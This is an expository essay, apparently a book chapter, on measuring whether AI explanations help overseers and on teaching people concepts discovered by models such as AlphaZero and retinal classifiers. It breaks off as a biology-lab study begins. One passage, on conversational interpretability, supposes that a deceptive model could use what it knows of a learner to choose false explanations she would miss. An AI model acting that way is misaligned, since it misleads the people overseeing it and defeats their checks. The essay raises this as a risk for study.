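Someone who remembered a weight of 2 as 1.5 would have an error of 25%. In the health-risk part of the experiment, the groups differed clearly in how well they remembered the weights for the second disease, but their ratings of how helpful, easy to use and clear the explanations were did not differ significantly. Ratings alone would not have shown the difference in memory.

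However, participants were learning how the system weighs a patient's blood sugar, so remembering this well is medically useful only to the extent that the system is accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a model has learned a misleading relationship from its data, their explanations will convey it.

### Testing readers on new cases

To find out whether the manager has acquired the concept, an evaluator has to give her a transfer test, in which she works through new cases without the explanation or the model. The correct answers must come from specialists or from what later happened to the patients. If they come from the model, the test measures how well she can imitate the model.

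She might first sort 40 photographs into beaded and healthy veins, then study the explanations, and finally sort 40 photographs of different patients. A control group would take the same two tests without the explanations. The transfer gain is the change in the explained group's accuracy minus the change in the control group's:

transfer gain = (explained after − explained before) − (control after − control before)

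If accuracy rises from 55% to 75% in the group given explanations and from 55% to 69% in the control group, the gain from the explanations is 20 − 14, or 6 percentage points. Without a control group, the explanations would seem to have raised accuracy by 20 points.

The control group can improve because people get used to the task and because the second set of photographs may be easier. If the researchers chose people because they did badly on the first test, some will do better on the second because they were unlucky the first time. These influences affect both groups, so subtracting the control group's change removes them, provided that the researchers assign people to the groups at random.

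The meaning of the gain depends on what the control group does between the tests. If one group studies labelled photographs with written reasons while the control group does nothing, the gain includes whatever people learn from the labelled photographs alone. To measure the effect of the written reasons, researchers should give both groups the same labelled photographs.

The formula gives 28.4 points for Biederman and Shiffrar's chick experiment, but this is not strictly a transfer gain, because people sorted the same photographs both times.

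A large transfer gain is good evidence that an explanation has conveyed a concept, at least for cases like those in the test. A test soon after the lesson can't show whether people will remember the concept a month later, and a test with mostly ordinary cases gives little evidence of how they will handle rare ones. A large gain also doesn't show that people will use the concept at work, where the model's answer is already on the screen and easy to agree with.

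### Telling right answers from wrong ones

To measure how well an overseer separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers show her a set of the model's answers, some of them wrong, and record her verdicts. Discrimination is the difference between two rates:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The score is 1 for an overseer who makes no mistakes and 0 for one who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, such as an overseer who accepts everything.

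Researchers often report accuracy instead, which is the share of all her verdicts that are correct. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An overseer judges them without explanations and then, in a separate trial with equally difficult cases, with explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
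|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 66 | 80 | 80 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Her accuracy rises from 66% to 80%, but she catches only 4 errors, down from 10. She could have reached 80% by approving every answer without reading it.

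The improvement in accuracy depends on how often the model is right. With the explanations, she accepts 25 percentage points more of the model's right answers and 30 points more of its wrong ones. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, her accuracy changes by 0.25p − 0.30(1 − p), so it improves only when p is above about 0.55. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanations would reduce her accuracy from 60% to 57.5%.

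Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. With explanations, she rejects 20 fewer right answers but accepts 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times (20/6) as much harm as rejecting a right one, she does more harm with the explanations than without them. In a hospital, a missed case of severe disease could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary second opinion.

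Discrimination is also an imperfect measure, because it can fall when the overseer becomes more willing to accept answers, even if she notices as many flaws as before. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate her willingness to accept answers from her ability to notice flaws. The theory assumes that each answer gives her an impression of its quality and that she accepts the answer if this impression is above a threshold.

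If her impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, the rates in the table imply that their centres are 0.52 standard deviations apart without explanations and 0.80 with them. On this assumption, the explanations helped her tell right answers from wrong ones, but also made her so much readier to accept answers that she caught fewer errors. If she became strict enough to accept only 70% of right answers again, she would accept about 39% of wrong ones, compared with 50% without explanations. An evaluator could check the assumption by asking how confident she is in each verdict. If it holds, telling her to be stricter may help more than rewriting the explanations.

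Measuring discrimination precisely also requires many wrong answers. With only 20, each score in the example has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Even a high score doesn't show how she caught the errors. She may have learned the concept or relied on a letter from the eye clinic.

### When ratings and predictions mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two types of explanation and found that their scores depended on the task. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, predicted whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. One explanation showed four photographs of meals that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

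In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's decisions. In another, people made their own decisions with the system's recommendation in front of them, and 65 of them also saw explanations. Most of those who predicted the system (62%) preferred the example photographs, while most of those who made decisions (63%) preferred the ingredient lists. People predicted the system equally well with either explanation, at 64%, but in the decision task they caught more of its errors with the photographs:

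| Decision task | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Discrimination | 0.78 − 0.37 = 0.41 | 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the system was wrong had agreed with it. People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they missed more of the system's errors with them. Neither the prediction scores nor the ratings from the decision task would have shown this.

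Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People who have to predict a system's output must study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them and follow the recommendation. A small follow-up study supports this. Eleven people thought aloud while doing the decision task, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention, so asking people to think aloud may change the behaviour an evaluator wants to observe.

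Participants who saw explanations were right 74% of the time overall, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations. This is a real improvement, but participants could have scored 75% by always agreeing with the system. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, the study used a familiar subject and a simulated system, so its figures may not apply to specialist work.

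### Choosing a measure for the overseer's job

If the manager has to approve or reject the model's readings, the most relevant measure is discrimination, or how well she tells correct readings from incorrect ones. An evaluator should report it with the number of errors she catches and the score she would get by accepting every reading. If the model will not always be available, or she has to recognise beading herself, she needs explanations with a high transfer gain.

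Simulatability matters if the manager has to decide which patients or cameras the system is suitable for, because she needs to anticipate its mistakes. The test cases should resemble the photographs she will see. Faithfulness matters most to an engineer who wants to find out why the model fails and fix it. Agreement with expert reasoning helps an ophthalmologist check whether an explanation mentions the medically relevant signs. A developer can learn from low ratings that the manager will probably not read the explanation.

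If a clinician defers to the model, she mainly needs to know how often it is right about patients like hers. She can only learn that from a test of the model itself, however good its explanations are.

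## Teaching people concepts found in AI systems

Biederman and Shiffrar could ask a man who had sexed 55 million chicks where to look. But an AI system may rely on a pattern that no specialist has noticed, in which case someone has to find the pattern in the model before anyone can teach it. Researchers have tried this with chess, photographs of the retina and simulated images of black holes, and have tested whether people learned the patterns they found.

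### Finding chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In 2023, Schut and colleagues released the chess study in which they taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the raw scores.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For every position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, as many as 16,384 in some layers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a pattern in these numbers. They described the pattern with a concept vector, a list that contains one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

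To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, they picked positions in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, so it would be expected to score about 61% in a match against the weaker one. In each position, AlphaZero's search had a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. The researchers looked for a vector that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step, using as little total weight as possible:

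minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the concept vector with its n weights, and v · z is the score. The layer's numbers at step t are z⁺ₜ in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ in a rejected one. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the preferred line must outscore the rejected one by some margin for the answer to mean anything. Problems of this form are convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

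Suppose a layer had only three numbers. In the preferred line they are (5, 2, 7) and then (6, 3, 1), and in the rejected line they are (1, 2, 8) and then (2, 4, 1). A vector with weights (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line 5 against 1 at the first step and 6 against 2 at the second, so the first number alone is enough to distinguish the lines. Keeping the total weight small pushes most weights to zero, which fits the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. For plans that succeed by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

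The procedure produces many vectors, some of which describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first was whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector again scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also did better when tested on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

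The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from patterns in grandmasters' games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score was the error from the human patterns minus the error from AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.30 and 0.25 would give a score of 0.05. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

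The novelty score compares two samples of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A player may have had an idea that never appeared in the sampled games, so a positive score is weaker evidence that an idea is new than it may seem.

### Testing four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the study had all won world championship titles and were among the top 0.004% of ranked players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, so that the study could cover 13 in all.

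In the first phase, the grandmasters chose a move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concept was.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
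|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's final score is uncertain. The 2023 version gives 44%, which is 7 out of 16, and the 6-percentage-point improvement reported in the journal also fits 16 puzzles better than 15. The total barely changes whether the player had 15 puzzles or 16.

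Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the changes they describe vary so much that a standard error reflecting the differences between concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that standard error, so it is probably real but much less precise than the reported figure implies.

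### A concept that one grandmaster learned

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster made the natural move and developed a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further up the board, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

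This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White trades nine points for six by the usual count, and gets no immediate attack in return. White still stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were on its old square.

In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero began with a quiet queen move, as part of a plan that later required sacrificing a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural".

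Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They mapped how the concept relates to ones that already have human names, and found a link with "space", the chess term for how much of the board a player controls. They describe another concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. In the example of that concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and starts moving the pieces to the other side of the board.

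If the grandmaster did learn the first concept, which neither the teacher nor the researchers could state, this would be a counterexample to the pessimistic view that a concept can't be conveyed if nobody can put it into words.

### Doubts about the chess result

The main doubt is whether the players learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster may simply have concluded that the natural move was usually wrong and looked for a stranger one in the third phase. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think such experienced players already look for surprising moves routinely.

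A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test could have settled the question. The researchers made this comparison for their network students but not for the grandmasters. Few players are this strong, and each puzzle takes them a long time.

Each concept had four puzzles, so one unusually hard puzzle could change a score by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in difficulty and in how teachable the concepts were may have affected the scores. They call the study a proof of concept.

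The test counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. This matters less in chess than in medicine, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and imitating it will usually improve a player's game. Still, a player who found a different move of equal strength got no credit. Having a second strong program rate the moves would have shown whether the grandmasters played better or only more like AlphaZero.

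The teaching also used no words. The researchers chose this partly to avoid errors that a written explanation might introduce, and chess players are used to learning from puzzles grouped by theme. If it worked, it was because a grandmaster who sees a surprising move can work out most of the explanation. The hospital manager, who can't do that, could study the same positions for a month and learn very little.

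### From a network's cues to features that people can see

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists cannot do and have never been trained to do. The correct answers don't depend on the model. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs. It was right on 86.5% of photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

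This ability has little medical use, since doctors can look up a patient's sex. But the same fact makes it a convenient test case, because the records supply a correct answer for every photograph. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used it to find out whether people could learn what a network had discovered. They worked in four phases:

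1. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes because some diseases may be more common in one sex, and the network could have used the disease as a clue.
2. They studied heat maps and other visualisations of what the network responded to, and wrote down 14 differences that might exist between male and female eyes. Each had to be something they could measure.
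3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found significant differences in nine.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests, and confirmed five.

The male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and nodes, and the vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

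The second round of measurements was necessary because, with 14 tests, a difference could easily look significant by chance. If none of the differences existed and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Delavari and colleagues criticize an earlier study for comparing about 40 measurements in a single set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests.

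They treat the visualisations only as inspiration, because a heat map highlights an area without showing what the network found there. In their method, people guess what it found and then test those guesses on real eyes. However, the tests show that male and female eyes differ in these five features, not that the network relies on them. Four of the features concern the amount of blood vessel, so a learner may in effect have only two things to look for.

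Next, 26 ophthalmologists tried to classify photographs by sex, took a brief training session on the new features, and tried again. Before the training, they did no better than chance or a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their scores were significantly higher (p < 0.001).

The improvement was 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large, but we can't work out from an effect size alone how accurate the ophthalmologists became. For example, if their scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their average would rise from 50% to about 63%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would rise to about 76%.

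The abstract compares the performance of the 31 non-experts with that of the ophthalmologists before training, and reports a gain from training only for the ophthalmologists. The comparison shows that medical expertise did not help people see the difference unaided, but not that people without medical training would have learned the features as quickly.

They would probably have found it harder. "Darker around the optic disc" is a complete instruction for an ophthalmologist, who has looked at thousands of optic discs and knows how dark they usually are. The manager would first have to learn what an optic disc looks like and how much ordinary discs vary. So although the concept was new to the ophthalmologists, they already knew nearly everything they needed to learn it.

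The same group has since studied diabetic retinopathy, the disease in the manager's photograph. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied networks and explanation tools to 2,967 photographs to see whether diabetic damage looks different in men and women. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity and severity of disease so that a network could not use those differences to tell them apart.

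### Teaching with pairs of images

Delavari and colleagues had to put each feature into words before they could measure it. Another approach shows learners the difference without naming it.

An early example is *SCOUT*, a 2020 method by Wang and Vasconcelos that compares two classes of image and highlights the regions that distinguish them. People who learned from its explanations scored 95% on a test, compared with 60% and 77% in the other groups.

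Newer image generators can show what a difference looks like instead of only marking where it is. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that alters a photograph of one kind of thing just enough to turn it into another kind. Given a monarch butterfly, for instance, the system produces the same butterfly in the same pose, with the dark line across the wing that marks a viceroy.

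It uses a diffusion model, which creates images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a list of numbers that describes the image it should end up with. The system first works out the noise from which the model would recreate the original photograph. It then changes the description:

new description = c + ω × (average description of viceroys − average description of monarchs)

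Here c is the description of the original photograph and ω sets the strength of the change. When ω is 0, the model reproduces the original. Most of the picture stays the same as ω increases because the model starts from the same noise. Nobody has to know what distinguishes the two kinds. About 50 labelled images of each were enough for most of the collections that Chiquier and colleagues tried.

Chiquier and colleagues tested the method as a teaching aid, using images of butterflies and simulated images of black holes. The black hole images came from two types of simulation that treat the magnetic field differently. According to the researchers, astronomers had no established description of how the two sets of images differ. The altered images suggested that one type of simulation produces a less prominent bright ring and more uniform wisps of light.

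The participants were student volunteers who knew nothing about either subject, in three groups of ten. Everyone studied for three minutes and then classified 50 images. One group studied only ordinary labelled images. The other two studied these for one minute and then spent two minutes on videos in which an image changed from one kind to the other. DIFFusion generated the videos for one of these groups, and the best competing method generated them for the other.

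| What the group studied | Black holes, average score | Butterflies, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Labelled images and videos from the best competing method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Labelled images and videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The group that saw the competing method's videos did no better than the group that saw only labelled images, so showing people a transformation was not enough. The transformation has to leave everything else unchanged, which the competing method did less well. Scores also varied less among the DIFFusion learners. On butterflies, nine of the ten scored above 80%, whereas the scores of those who had studied only labelled images had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

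The groups were small, and the test came right after the lesson. But the study avoids two weaknesses of the chess experiment. It has comparison groups that spent the same time studying, and the correct answers come from the species and the type of simulation, not from the system that taught the participants.

This method could help the manager, who struggles because any two photographs of retinas differ in dozens of ways. She could watch the veins in a single photograph change from healthy to beaded while everything else stayed the same. Chiquier and colleagues tried something similar with cross-sectional images of the retina. Their system flattened the small bumps caused by drusen, which are deposits that form under the retina. They did not test whether people learned from these images.

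The method's main weakness is that its simple arithmetic picks up every average difference between two collections of images, including accidental ones. When Chiquier and colleagues tried to turn images of squirreltail, a grass from dry places, into images of Canada wild rye, which grows in damper ones, the system changed the background more than the plant. They consider this a useful way to discover biases in a collection, but it would teach a learner to identify the grasses by the scenery. She would still do well on a test with photographs from the same collection, so only photographs taken elsewhere would reveal the mistake.

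### Asking a model what its words mean

Some concepts cannot be shown in pictures. The argument for coining new words for machine concepts has led to experiments with language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a neologism is a word added to a model's vocabulary and trained to stand for a concept.

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word with its own list and left everything else in the model unchanged. They took ordinary questions, added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with an answer that had the desired quality, such as being only one sentence long. Training adjusted the new word's numbers until the model tended to give answers of that kind. For each simple concept, they used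 2,100 such examples with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google.

The researchers could then ask the model what the new word meant. After they trained one word on wrong answers, the model described such answers as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared them to "a digital shrug". Its training examples did not describe the word.

Such a description might be invented, so the researchers check it with a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. They remove the new word from the request, put the description in its place, and see whether the model behaves in the same way. They measure how much of the gap the description closes between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples:

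share of gap closed = (score with description − normal score) / (score in training examples − normal score)

One word, for example, stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, it suggested "lack", among others. The suggestion looked like a mistake, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, which closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples.

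Asking for a "lack" answer also shortened the responses of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably change what models do but make no sense to people when used this way. Similarly, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it wrong more often.

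The new words closed 92% of the gap on average across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and long answers. Longer descriptions closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%. The researchers produced the longer descriptions by asking Gemma 12 questions and having a stronger model summarise its replies.

Some failures don't show in the averages. One new word, which made Gemma use "like" far more often than normal, closed the whole gap, but the long description closed only 32% of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this partial success may come from the stronger model detecting how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies, not from anything Gemma wrote about the new word. A model can therefore acquire a habit it can't describe, much like tacit knowledge in people.

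Plug-in evaluation is limited for an overseer's purposes because the learner is again a model. The word "lack" passes the test quite well, but the manager would learn nothing from it or be misled by it. Researchers would have to run a simulatability test with human readers to find out whether a description helps people.

The concepts in these experiments were also mostly ones that people already had. This made good descriptions easy to recognise, but the experiments provide little evidence about concepts that only a model has. The closest case was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a quality for which people have no everyday word. When asked for such an answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given a few examples instead. People could use this word to steer the model without understanding what it meant.

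### How much the learners already knew

The experiments with human learners differ greatly in what people brought to them:

| Learners | What they already knew | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grandmasters | Almost everything people know about chess | AlphaZero's moves in 12 to 16 puzzles, without words | From 25% to 47% correct; no control group |
| 26 ophthalmologists | The anatomy of the retina, but not how it differs by sex | A brief training session on features stated in words | From chance to significantly better |
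| Students learning about black holes | Nothing about the subject | Two minutes of transforming images after one minute of labelled ones | 90.8%, against 78.6% with labelled images alone |
| Students learning about butterflies | Nothing about the subject | The same | 87.8%, against 61.6% with labelled images alone |

Prior knowledge may still matter, even though the students knew least and scored highest. They chose between two labels, so they could score 50% by guessing, while a grandmaster had to find one move among dozens. The students' concepts also had few prerequisites, since anyone with normal eyesight can notice a dark line on a wing or a fainter ring of light once it appears and disappears in front of them. AlphaZero's concept of a provoked weakness consists of other chess concepts, so a beginner could study the same position at length without seeing that the king's shelter had changed.

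The butterfly experiment comes closest to the hospital manager's situation, since specialists had the concept and the learners did not. She would still find venous beading harder, because healthy veins also vary and beading differs only in degree. For a concept like this, she would probably need both the transforming images and some basic anatomy.

People in these experiments were never asked to accept or reject a system's answers. The students could tell the butterflies apart afterwards, but nobody tested whether they would have caught a wrong label that an AI system gave with high confidence.

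### Models that teach in conversation

These lessons were the same for every learner, whatever she already knew, whereas a human tutor would ask questions first. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should do the same. The model would explain itself over many turns of conversation, keep track of what the user understands, and adapt its explanations, rather than leaving researchers to examine it from outside. They hope this would let people learn concepts that only models now have.

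Such a model might have the manager point to the most uneven-looking vein in the retinal photograph. If she pointed to a place where an artery crosses a vein, her answer would reveal which prerequisite she was missing, and the model could show her several crossings in healthy eyes before returning to beading.

Teaching through conversation is difficult to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Two people may have entirely different conversations with the same model, and a good result may depend as much on the learner's questions as on the model's teaching. Researchers cannot give everyone the same explanation, but they could randomly assign people to either a conversation or a fixed lesson and give both groups the same test.

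Kim and colleagues also warn that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, because it trades some completeness for interaction and depends on the model's cooperation. Keeping track of what the manager understands helps a model teach her, but a deceptive model could use the same ability to work out which false explanation she would fail to notice.

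She could partly protect herself by taking a transfer test on photographs the model had not chosen. If the model had taught her a false idea of beading, her score would probably show it. But where neither specialists nor later events can supply the correct answers, a well-taught learner and a deceived one could come away equally confident, and nobody could tell them apart.

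## Language models as teachers of practical expertise

A model that tutored the hospital manager would be most useful if it could tell her what ophthalmologists know but don't say. This may be possible, because a language model can compare hundreds of examples of expert work with beginners' attempts at the same task and write down how they differ, whereas an interviewer has to rely on what experts report. Two randomised experiments tested whether novices do better practical work with a model's help. There was a clear benefit when novices wrote replies to children who had made mistakes in mathematics, but not when novices worked in a biology laboratory.

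### Steps from 320 tutoring exchanges

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses real tutoring conversations that Rose Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Each conversation ends with a mistake by a pupil in first to fifth grade. For each one, the collection includes the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert maths teacher would have given instead.

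In one exchange, a pupil was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and answered ten. The novice tutor told the pupil it was a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the ones Mike eats.

Wang's team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and summarised their thinking in three steps. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Each step has a list of options, such as "careless" or "guess" for the type of error.

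Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges, with both replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps for the tutor: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check the pupil's understanding and end with encouragement. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any exchanges and a three-step guide from the exchanges.

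The researchers then recruited people without maths tutoring experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four of the groups received a guide. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, and the groups with a guide also saw how two of its steps applied to those examples. After one practice question, each participant replied to five mistakes.

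GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, meaning how well they helped the pupil learn from the error, and for caring. The gap to the experts is the average of the two differences:

gap = ½ × [(expert's usefulness − novice's usefulness) + (expert's caring − novice's caring)]

If an expert's reply scores 7 for usefulness and 8 for caring, and a novice's scores 7 and 5, the gap is 1.5 points. These were the results for the 456 people in the final sample:

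| Guidance | People | Average gap to experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the exchanges | 85 | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| GPT-4o's three-step guide from the exchanges | 94 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| The experts' own account | 87 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| GPT-4o's eight-step guide from the exchanges | 91 | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

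A negative gap means the novices scored slightly higher than the experts. The eight-step guide beat the experts' account by 0.52 points (p < 0.01). This comparison is more precise than the overlapping intervals suggest, because all the groups replied to conversations from the same pool, so their scores share much of the uncertainty.

### Kinder replies or better teaching?

Most of the eight-step guide's advantage over the experts' account came from its scores for caring, which were 0.82 points higher. The usefulness scores did not differ significantly, and the overall figures imply a difference of only about 0.2 points. A novice can therefore close much of the gap by being nicer. About 60% of replies in the eight-step group opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guide GPT-4o had written without the exchanges. A nice reply is not always useful,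 since the tutor who awarded a point for ten cookies was also nice but did not help the pupil subtract.

The form of the two texts may also explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's guide gives direct instructions, such as beginning by acknowledging the pupil's effort. Wang's team wrote the experts' account to describe how experts make decisions. It mentions encouragement only as one of many options, which a novice with five replies to write could easily overlook. The experts' account might have worked just as well if it had been rewritten as a list of instructions.

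Cho and colleagues take their result as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but it's weak evidence that a model can state what experts cannot. "Start by acknowledging the effort" is easy to put into words, and the four tutors would probably have agreed at once if an interviewer had suggested it, much as the chick sexer Heimer Carlson recognised the difference in Biederman and Shiffrar's sketches. The model does seem to have found something that experts hadn't emphasised, which is useful.

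It is also unclear how much of the guide came from the experts' replies. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies, following different guides. General tips on correcting students, taken from two university web pages, produced overall scores about as high as the eight-step guide. Replies based on the eight-step guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, so the guide probably contains something specific to mathematics. The researchers did not test the web tips on human novices.

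Cho and colleagues repeated this experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, which wrote the guides and replies and scored the replies. Guides the models wrote from the exchanges did not lead to significantly better replies than guides they wrote without the exchanges. Newer models may already have learned most of this advice from what people have written about teaching. But when GPT-4o had only one to three exchanges, its guides led to replies that scored near or below the experts' level, and the replies improved when it had many more. This suggests that GPT-4o did learn something from the experts.

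### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o wrote the guides and also scored the replies, so it might have preferred replies that followed its own advice. The researchers had a model from another company, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also asked eight experienced tutors to rate 40 replies, including some that GPT-4o had written. The rank correlation between the tutors' ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores are least reliable for usefulness, which matters most to a pupil who can't subtract.

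Excluding some participants may have made the guides look better than they were. Each group started with 100 people, and the researchers dropped those who ignored the instructions or could not tell which steps had been missing from their guide. This removed only one person from the group without guidance, but between 6 and 15 from each of the others. If careless participants stayed in the unguided group but were dropped from the others, the guided groups would score higher even if the guides were useless. The comparison between the experts' account and the eight-step guide is less affected, because those groups lost more similar numbers of people (13 and 9).

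The effects were also small compared with the differences between individual replies. In a simpler analysis, the type of guidance explained about 1% of the variation in the gap, and the experts' account was not clearly better than no guidance. The interval around the average gap of −0.09 includes a shortfall of 0.6 points, so the result does not show that novices had become as good as experts.

The participants wrote their replies after a brief introduction, and nobody retested them. No pupil read the replies, so the experiment can't show whether any child would have learned more.

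### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Companies and governments worry that language models could teach novices practical biology skills that they might misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

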